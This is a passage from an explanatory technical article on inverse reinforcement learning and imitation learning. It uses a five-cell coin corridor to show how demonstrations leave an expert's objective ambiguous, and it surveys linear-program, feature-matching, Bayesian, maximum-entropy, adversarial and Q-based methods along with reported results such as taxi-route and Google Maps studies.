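# Inferring an objective from expert demonstrations and testing whether a learned policy pursues it on new inputs

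## Experts, reward functions and policies: the basic ideas

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. An expert, usually a person, performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. An algorithm then uses these recordings, called demonstrations, to search for a reward function, a rule that scores each step, under which the expert's actions make sense. Researchers have used IRL to predict taxi routes, teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and study animal behaviour. Imitation learning also starts from demonstrations but produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. People build both kinds of system to act in situations that no demonstration covers. How well the systems perform there depends partly on which objective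 they learned from the data, and the data often fit more than one.

### A corridor with a coin at the end

Suppose a player starts in the left-hand cell of a five-cell corridor, with a coin in the right-hand cell. At every step the player moves one cell left or right (a step into an end wall leaves the player in place), and the round ends at the coin. An expert plays a hundred rounds and walks four steps right in each. "Reach the coin" and "go right" both explain every move equally well. A thousand more rounds would not show which one the expert is pursuing, because the coin is always in the same cell.

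The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin sits at the far right. Touching an obstacle between them kills the character, and only the coin earns any reward. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, expresses the ambiguity in one line of algebra: on such levels, the reward for getting the coin and the reward for getting to the right are the same function, so the same policies maximise both.

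Suppose the expert's objective was to get the coin. The recovered reward is the function an algorithm returns after processing the demonstrations, and it might score the coin, the right-hand cell or some blend of the two. The behavioural objective of a policy trained afterwards is the objective that best describes what the policy does, including on inputs absent from training. Any two of these can differ. An algorithm can recover "right-hand cell" from an expert who cared only about coins. A policy can also pursue the wrong objective even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded agents only for getting the coin, but when the coin was not at the end of the level, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

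To find out which objective a corridor policy pursues, a tester has to change the corridor. If the player starts in the middle cell and the coin is at the left-hand end, the two candidate objectives require opposite first moves. A test situation like this is called a discriminating environment.

### States, returns and feature counts

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state must contain everything that affects what happens next, so in the corridor it consists of the player's cell and the coin's cell. That makes 25 states, and the demonstrations visit only the five in which the coin lies at the right-hand end. The two rewards are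 different functions, but they differ only in states that no demonstration visits.

The return of a round is the sum of its scores, with each step of delay shrinking a score by the factor $\gamma$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

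where $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, that is, the value of $R$ for the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state that follows. Let the step onto the target cell score 1 and every other step 0, and set $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert's four steps then earn $0.9^3 = 0.729$, whether the target is the coin or the right-hand cell.

Expected return, $J$, does not depend on what a policy would do in states it never enters. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can reach the highest possible $J$ and still choose badly in states that it visits with probability zero. A perfect training score is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour in states the policy never reaches during training.

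The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. If the player acts optimally after that action, this return is the optimal Q-value, $Q^{*}(s,a)$. In the cell next to the coin, the optimal Q-value is 1 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left, because a player who steps left can still turn round and collect the coin two steps later.

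Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi$ lists measurable facts about a step and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted counts of what it runs into:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad J(\pi) = \theta^{\top}\mu(\pi).$$

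In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that a learned policy with the same feature expectations as the expert gets the same return under the true weights, even though nobody knows what those weights are.

In the corridor, this leaves the individual weights undetermined. Take two features, "steps onto the coin" and "steps onto the right-hand cell". The expert's count for each is 0.729, so the return is $0.729\,(\theta_{\text{coin}} + \theta_{\text{right}})$ and only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 3 and −2 all fit, although the last pair strongly rewards stepping onto the coin and penalizes stepping onto the right-hand cell.

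### The inverse problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards it receives for its actions to gradually find a policy with a high expected return. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as the reverse, in which the learner starts with a decision process without its reward function and a set of demonstrations (or, ideally, the expert's whole policy), and must find the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour. Classical versions also assume that the dynamics are known. The learner can then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered reward to obtain a policy.

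Behaviour cloning learns a policy without inferring a reward. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and trains a model to predict the action from the state, just as a model might be trained to predict a diagnosis from a scan. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires no assumption that the expert's actions were good ones. It also requires no knowledge of the dynamics. However, the clone has nothing to plan with, so if pressing "right" stops working, a table of what the expert pressed doesn't show what to press instead.

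Economists were the first to study the inverse problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, an approach now called revealed preference. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which performance measures a given control rule would optimise, and he answered the question for linear systems with quadratic losses. Others tried the same inversion on people steering machines by hand. In econometrics, Rawat and Rust trace a line from Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of one-off choices to Rust's 1987 extension to choices that unfold over time. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng gave it a formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to discover what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They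 also found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, including, as Arora and Doshi remark, the reward that is zero everywhere.

### Three models of how an expert chooses

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward relates to the expert's actions. For example, if the algorithm assumed that the corridor expert was playing to lose, the same hundred rounds would be evidence that coins are bad. Skalse and Abate identify three behavioural models that underlie most of the IRL literature.

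Perfect optimality is the one Ng and Russell used. The expert takes only actions with the highest optimal Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s,a').$$

If we assume the expert always acts optimally, a single mistaken step left in the corridor rules out both "reach the coin" and "go right" as explanations of the recording. The only rewards that still fit are odd ones, such as the reward that is zero everywhere.

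Boltzmann rationality makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s,a')\right)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimality. The model also predicts where mistakes are more likely. With $\beta = 20$, the corridor expert steps right about 98% of the time in the cell next to the coin but only 81% of the time in the starting cell, because a wasted step reduces the discounted return less when the coin is far away.

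Maximum causal entropy changes what the expert is maximising. The expert collects reward plus a bonus for keeping each choice random:

$$J_{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\left(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum again has an exponential form,

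$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{S}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{S}(s,a')/\alpha\right)},$$

but with a "soft" Q-value in place of the optimal one:

$$Q^{S}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right].$$

The two noisy models look alike but treat later actions differently. A Boltzmann expert values each action as if every later action will be optimal, but then errs again at the next step. Under maximum causal entropy, the value of an action takes later randomness into account. In the corridor the difference is small. With $\alpha = 0.05$, which matches $\beta = 20$, the chance of stepping right from the starting cell is about 78% instead of 81%. The difference can matter more where a later mistake has serious consequences. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a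 slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes badly wrong after one missed connection.

Rawat and Rust add an interpretation of the noise from economics. The same probabilities arise if the expert never randomises but responds to temporary influences that the observer cannot see, provided those influences follow a particular statistical distribution. An odd action could therefore be a lapse or a taste for variety, or it could be the right action for a reason missing from the data. The difference matters to anyone who wants a machine to improve on the expert, but the fitted formula is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

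None of the three models distinguishes between the two candidate rewards in the corridor. Each computes its probabilities from the reward and the dynamics, and because the coin is always at the right-hand end, the two rewards are identical on every state that occurs.

### Is a reward a better description of a task than a policy?

Behaviour cloning is simpler, so the inverse problem needs a justification. The most common one comes from Ng and Russell, whom The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes as calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This seems obviously right in the corridor, where "one point for reaching the coin" is a single line that holds for any length, while a policy has to list an action for every combination of player and coin positions. On transfer, Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in the environment, such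 as in how noisily actions take effect, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. What the expert cares about has not changed, so a learner with the reward can plan again.

Economists rely on the same argument when they predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data reveal little about the effects of a lower tax. Because a description of current behaviour was not enough to predict those effects, the study inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other tax rates.

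However, this claim conflates the expert's reward with the reward an algorithm recovers. The coin reward transfers well because it is the right one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that because many rewards share one optimal policy, it is unclear whether the recovered reward will lead to the expert's behaviour once the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate show one way a recovered reward can depend on the environment's dynamics. Any reward that depends on where a step ends up can be averaged over outcomes and rewritten as a reward for the action alone, but the two versions are equivalent only for one set of dynamics. If the corridor floor is slippery and a step right fails one time in five, then "0.8 points for stepping right in the fourth cell" is an accurate summary of the coin reward, but it becomes wrong when the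 floor is dry.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small decision processes with 20 states and five actions. Each learner drew 100 expert trajectories from a pool of ten training dynamics, which differed from one another either evenly or unevenly. They then measured each learner's worst loss of true reward across 1,000 sets of dynamics it had not seen.

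| How the learner used the demonstrations | Evenly varied pool | Unevenly varied pool |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation across varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, all ten environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, recovering a reward worked worse than copying the expert, which is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that recovering a reward works better. The larger gains came from varying the environments. On the evenly varied pool, even an imitation method that never infers a reward did far better once it had seen several environments. The claim still has some support, because among the learners that saw varied dynamics, those that recovered a reward did better on both pools, and by a wide margin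 on the uneven pool when the learner chose where the expert should demonstrate. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, which favours IRL more than human data would.

Reward functions can be large, so the word "succinct" also needs some care. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of has a reward function with 360 million parameters. It inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

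There are also tasks that no standard reward function can describe, as Ho, Littman and colleagues proved. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and the task is to use the same side both times. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, then both doors must be optimal in each room, so left-right is optimal too. A reward that depends on only one step at a time cannot rule out left-right unless the state also records which door the agent used before.

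### What can change between training and use

A difference between the situations seen in training and those met later is a distribution shift. The parts of a decision process suggest where to look for one, and the literature on transfer deals mainly with these kinds:

- New layouts or observations. The coin lies in another cell, or somebody has repainted it and the policy works from a camera image.
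- New starting states. The corridor now extends further to the left, and the player begins in a stretch where no demonstration took place.
- New dynamics. The floor becomes slippery, or the left and right buttons trade places.
- A new discount factor. Put a token worth 0.5 one step to the left of the player and a coin worth 1 four steps to the right, and let the round end at whichever the player reaches first. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the coin is worth 0.729 and the player should go right. At $\gamma = 0.7$ it is worth 0.343 and the token wins.

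These shifts cause different problems. Swapping the buttons makes a cloned policy fail but doesn't affect the coin reward. A longer corridor may leave the clone with no relevant examples. Skalse and Abate found that, for all three standard behavioural models, the ambiguity of the recovered reward is harmless if the reward is used in the environment it was inferred from. This is no longer guaranteed when the dynamics or the discount factor change.

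A shift can also be severe without revealing anything about objectives. As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "go right" are the same function on every state that can occur, so adding ice to the floor or changing the starting cell or discount factor will not distinguish them. A policy that copes with these changes has shown that it is competent, but only a round with the coin somewhere else can show whether it is pursuing the coin or just going right.

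## Fitting a reward function to the demonstrations

When there are only two or three candidate objectives, an observer can calculate how probable each one makes the expert's recorded actions and compare the results, without a special algorithm. Many published algorithms do much the same thing for sets of candidates too large to list.

### Comparing two candidates directly

Suppose the corridor player comes to a junction, and this time the coin lies to the left. For illustration, let going left be worth 2 more than going right under "reach the coin" and 1 less under "go right". A Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$ and two available actions goes left with probability

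$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = Q^{*}(\text{left}) - Q^{*}(\text{right}).$$

The probability of a left turn is 0.881 if the expert wants the coin and 0.269 if the expert wants to go right, so one left turn is about 3.3 times as likely if the expert wants the coin. If the choices are independent, the ratios multiply, and five left turns are about 377 times as likely. An observer who initially thought "go right" was a hundred times more plausible would now favour the coin by almost 4 to 1.

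The inference can tolerate occasional mistakes by the expert. A right turn has probability 0.119 under "reach the coin" and 0.731 under "go right", so four left turns and one right turn still favour the coin by about 19 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, which models a less reliable expert, the same five left turns favour the coin by only 27 to 1.

If the coin is back at the right-hand end and both objectives have the same gap in value, each recorded move is equally probable under either objective. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1, however many demonstrations are recorded. Unequal gaps would change the ratio, but that change would only be evidence of how strongly the expert prefers the right-hand end, not of what the expert wants there.

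This procedure ranks only the candidates on the list, so the best of them may still explain the demonstrations poorly. The list also can't include every possible candidate, because even the corridor's five cells allow infinitely many combinations of scores.

### Linear programs

Ng and Russell's paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from an expert whose whole policy is known and optimal. Let $a_1$ be the expert's action in each state, $P_a$ the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ a list with one score per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the definition of the Q-value. In terms of the scores, it reads

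$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The matrix inverse turns scores into long-run values, and the bracket in front of it compares the states the two actions lead to. Every inequality is linear in $R$, so a standard linear-programming solver can search for scores that satisfy them all.

A reward of zero everywhere passes every test, so the solver still needs a criterion for choosing among solutions. Ng and Russell's heuristic is to choose the reward that maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states. Brown University's course slides (2024) list two fixes for this objective. The program must cap the size of each reward, because multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the gaps by ten. It can also subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour reward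 functions that are zero in most states.

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. Assume the player collects a cell's score on stepping onto it, scores lie between −1 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Without a penalty, the program returns +1 for the right-hand cell and −1 for the other four. With $\lambda = 1$, it returns −1 for the first three cells and 0 for the last two. The second answer also makes every recorded move optimal, but it describes an expert who is moving away from the left-hand side and has no goal. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the penalty.

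Two further programs relax the assumptions. For very large or continuous state spaces, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the program checks the inequalities only at sampled states. It uses a soft penalty for violations because there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality. When the learner has recordings instead of the full policy, it estimates the expert's return from them and looks for weights that give the expert a higher return than the other policies tried so far. The Brown slides describe this last algorithm as impractical but an important first step.

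### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that first step into a method with guarantees. They were thinking of tasks such as driving, where a person trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane without being able to state the weights. Their algorithm needs the features, the expert's average discounted feature counts $\mu_E$, and a way to compute the best policy for any given weights. It then runs as follows:

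1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights $\theta$, of length at most 1, under which the expert's return exceeds that of every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies (the learner draws one at random before each round) has feature counts within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Equal counts would mean equal returns, as before, and nearly equal counts mean nearly equal returns. If the true reward is $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ with weights of length at most 1, the difference in return is

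$$\left|\theta^{*\top}\mu(\pi) - \theta^{*\top}\mu_E\right| \le \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert \, \lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The bound holds for all such weights at once. Abbeel and Ng say openly that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward.

In the corridor example, the learner uses the two features from before, "steps onto the coin" and "steps onto the right-hand cell", and starts with a policy that always walks left. That policy's feature counts are both zero and the expert's are both 0.729, so equal weights of about 0.71 give the widest margin. The optimal policy for those weights walks right and matches the expert's counts exactly, so the loop ends. The learner plays perfectly, but the recovered reward gives the coin and the cell equal weight. If a tester later moved the coin to the left-hand end and started the player in the middle, these weights would favor neither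 direction.

Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations. With $k$ features, a tolerated loss of $\epsilon$ and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^{2}} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This gives about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, and 95% confidence. That number is sufficient even in the worst case, and fewer may be enough. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error. The learner reproduces an expert's consistent faults along with the skill, because the faults also show up in the feature counts.

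### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the likelihood comparison from a short list to the whole space of reward functions. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward is before any data, and updates it on the recorded pairs of state and action:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s_i, a_i; R)\right)}{\sum_{a} \exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s_i, a; R)\right)}.$$

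The product assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy and isn't experimenting to learn the task. The resulting posterior distribution gives some probability to every reward that fits the recordings and that the prior didn't rule out.

The prior encodes knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which most states have negligible reward, and one with peaks at both extremes for planning tasks with a few goals. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior under which neighbouring states have similar rewards, reasoning that a locked door hardly matters once the player holds the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case of their approach. When the expert is optimal and its policy is fully specified, the program returns the most probable reward under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, so its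 sparsity penalty amounts to an assumption that most rewards are close to zero.

No formula gives the posterior, so the algorithm draws samples from it. The sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible rewards in small random steps. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and checks whether the current policy is still optimal under it. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes little computation because the reward has barely changed. It then accepts or rejects the move according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. After enough steps, the sampler has visited each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

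Someone who needs a policy must still reduce the distribution to one decision. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. In the corridor, if the posterior is split evenly between the two objectives, the mean reward gives half a point to each target. Feature matching produced the same blend, but here the observer can see from the posterior that the blend reflects uncertainty about which objective is correct.

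Experiments on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm, using two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One had stopped learning before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method estimated the true reward substantially more accurately, and its policies earned more of that reward.

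The main drawback of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the computation it requires, because each evaluation of the likelihood needs optimal Q-values, and finding them means solving a planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples Q-values and computes the reward that each set implies, which takes far less computation than planning. This calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the sampler can use gradients instead of a random walk. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and was the first sampler of its kind to handle continuous spaces.

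### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to feature matching and removed an ambiguity in it. Many different mixtures of paths have the same average feature counts as the expert. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has a simple form. If $f_\tau$ is the total of the features along a path $\tau$, then

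$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} f_\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta^{\top} f_{\tau'})}.$$

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the expert's feature counts minus the model's:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta) f_\tau.$$

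Suppose an expert chooses between two paths and takes the first 80% of the time. The only feature is 1 on the first path and 0 on the second. When its weight $\theta$ is 0, the model takes each path half the time, so the gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and the weight should rise. It stops rising when the model also takes the first path 80% of the time, which requires $e^{\theta}/(e^{\theta}+1) = 0.8$, or $\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the expert always took the first path, the gradient would never reach zero and the weight would grow without limit. Practical versions therefore stop training early or penalise large weights.

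When two features always occur together, this gradient gives their weights identical updates. In the corridor with the coin at the end, for example, "coin" and "right-hand cell" have the same counts in the data and in every path the model covers. Weights that start at 0 and 0 therefore finish equal, and weights that start at 1 and 0 stay exactly 1 apart. The starting values, not the data, determine how the reward is divided between the two features.

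Because a large environment has too many paths to enumerate, the algorithm works backwards from the end states, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow each action. It uses these sums to calculate the probability of each action. A forward pass then applies those probabilities from the start and calculates how often the model is expected to visit each state, which is all the information required to compute the second term of the gradient.

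Modelling whole paths gives different predictions from modelling one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. The action-by-action Boltzmann model predicts an even split at each fork, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum entropy model, which compares whole paths, gives each route a third. They tested the difference on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type and turns. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method, and 72.4% for a rule that always predicted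 the fastest route. The gains over the other models are statistically significant but modest.

The path formula can fail where actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which a shortcut reaches the goal half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gives a reward of −100. Extending the formula in the obvious way treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small fixed penalty, so it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. The causal version, introduced in the previous section as a behavioural model, avoids this error because it randomises only over the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer also show that the gradient keeps its form when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. The feature-matching argument no longer applies in that case, but the likelihood can still be maximised.

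### Routes for Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road graph with 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the study discussed in the previous section. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward for each and compressed the graph. Compression alone made training 2.7 times faster. The final global run used 1.4 GPU-years of computation, spread over a large cluster.

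Barnes and colleagues also developed an algorithm that includes three older methods as special cases. It assumes that a traveller chooses noisily among all routes for the first $H$ steps and then takes the single best route. Setting $H = 0$ gives a margin-based method, $H = 1$ gives the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL, and unlimited $H$ gives maximum entropy. The best setting, $H = 10$, was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70% faster. The researchers suspect that people plan this way, weighing the next few turns carefully and approximating the rest, but the result doesn't establish it.

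They measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's route. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from about 43% to about 50%, which is the 16% relative gain in the previous section. The 24% gain was for two-wheelers in a smaller set of test cities.

The choice of algorithm accounted for little of this. These are the shares of exactly matched driving routes in nine test cities:

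| Fitting method | Weighted sum of features | Neural network plus one parameter per road |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian (most probable reward) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixed horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The three methods that allow for noise are within half a point of one another in each column, while the richer reward adds almost five points to each. So for predicting behaviour in a known environment with plenty of data, what the reward could express mattered more than which of these three methods fitted it.

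However, at least one of the extra parameters compensated for a map error instead of capturing a preference. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which cancelled the error. The bonus improves the recommended routes, but drivers have no preference for passing the gate, so the recovered reward differs from the expert's objective here. If somebody corrected the map, the bonus would make the model favor that road without good reason.

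### Adversarial methods

The methods so far need either the dynamics or a practical way to plan with them, and a robot learning to pour water has neither. This makes the second term of the maximum entropy gradient hard to compute, because it requires paths that the current reward would produce. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates that term using paths sampled from a policy trained alongside the reward. It gives each path the weight $\exp(r(\tau))/q(\tau)$, its exponentiated reward divided by the probability $q(\tau)$ that the policy would produce it. The weights correct for the difference between the policy's paths and those the current reward would produce, so the policy needs only a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change of the reward.

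An alternative is to skip the reward. In 2016 Ho and Ermon, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed GAIL, which sets a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. If $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the learner, the two networks play the game

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

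The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one round of training. The current policy acts in the environment, the classifier takes a gradient step to separate the new trajectories from the expert's, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with $\log D$ as its cost. The entropy term $H(\pi)$ keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too early. The method doesn't require known dynamics, but the learner must act many times in the environment or a simulator.

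*Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes the classifier's score for each step as a surrogate that measures how similar the learner is to the expert. This is more accurate than treating the score as the expert's reward. When the imitation succeeds, the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, its output is then 0.5 everywhere. Every action therefore earns the same score, $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. A new learner trained on that score in the corridor would do best to avoid the coin. At $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the coin earns about 2.4 before the round ends, whereas wandering forever earns 6.9.

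Constant scores can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer report that a fixed positive score at every step is enough to produce competent-looking movement in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose round ends when it falls. A good result on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of what reward an algorithm has learned. They recommend comparing algorithms on rounds of fixed length.

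Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, keeps the contest but builds the classifier so that a reward remains at the end. Here $D$ is the probability that a step came from the expert:

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

At convergence $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this forces $\exp f$ to equal the expert's action probability, so $f$ retains information about the expert. Specifically, $f$ equals the soft advantage, which is the soft Q-value of an action minus the soft value of the state, and which mixes the reward with the results of planning. The terms in $h$ are meant to absorb the planning part. They have the form of reward shaping, an adjustment that changes individual scores without changing the best policy. Ideally, $g$ then contains only the reward.

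Gleave and Toyer give three conditions under which AIRL can determine the reward up to a constant. The true reward must depend only on the state, actions must have deterministic outcomes, and the states must be "linked", meaning that any two can be reached in one step from the same state or are joined by a chain of such pairs. A grid on which every move leads to a neighbouring cell does not meet the last condition, because if the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the black ones never link to the white ones. The corridor meets it only because a step into the left-hand wall leaves the player in place. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games meet it. They also point out that $f$ need not be a soft advantage at any moment during training, so the theory explains why AIRL tends to work but does not prove that it converges.

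### Learning Q-values directly

Adversarial training can be unstable, because each network is chasing a target that the other keeps moving. One remedy is to have only one network. Write $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ for the soft value of a state, with $\alpha = 1$. A table of soft Q-values then determines a policy, through the exponential formula, and also a reward, because the definition of the soft Q-value works in reverse:

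$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Gleave and Toyer show that, under maximum causal entropy, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations equals the expert's return minus the soft value of the starting state, up to a constant. Maximising the first term raises the reward for what the expert did, while subtracting the second limits the reward available from everything the expert could have done. In the two-path example, the expression $0.8\theta - \ln(e^{\theta} + 1)$ peaks at $\theta = \ln 4$, as before. Replacing $r$ with the formula above gives an objective that depends only on $Q$ and can be optimised without an inner planning problem or an opponent.

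IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) builds on this idea and adds a penalty that keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit. It can learn from a fixed set of recordings because its objective needs only the expert's transitions. It yields the policy directly, but recovering the reward takes one further calculation. That calculation is necessary before moving to a new environment, because Q-values depend on the dynamics of the old one.

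*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard non-adversarial methods all maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, some only implicitly. It also introduces a procedure with a guarantee those methods lacked, that no update lowers this likelihood. Each update constructs a simpler function that equals the likelihood at the current reward and lies below it everywhere else, then moves to a reward that raises the simpler function. The likelihood must rise at least as much. The practical version matched or beat the best existing methods on simulated robots and on recordings of animal behaviour.

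### Matching more than the average

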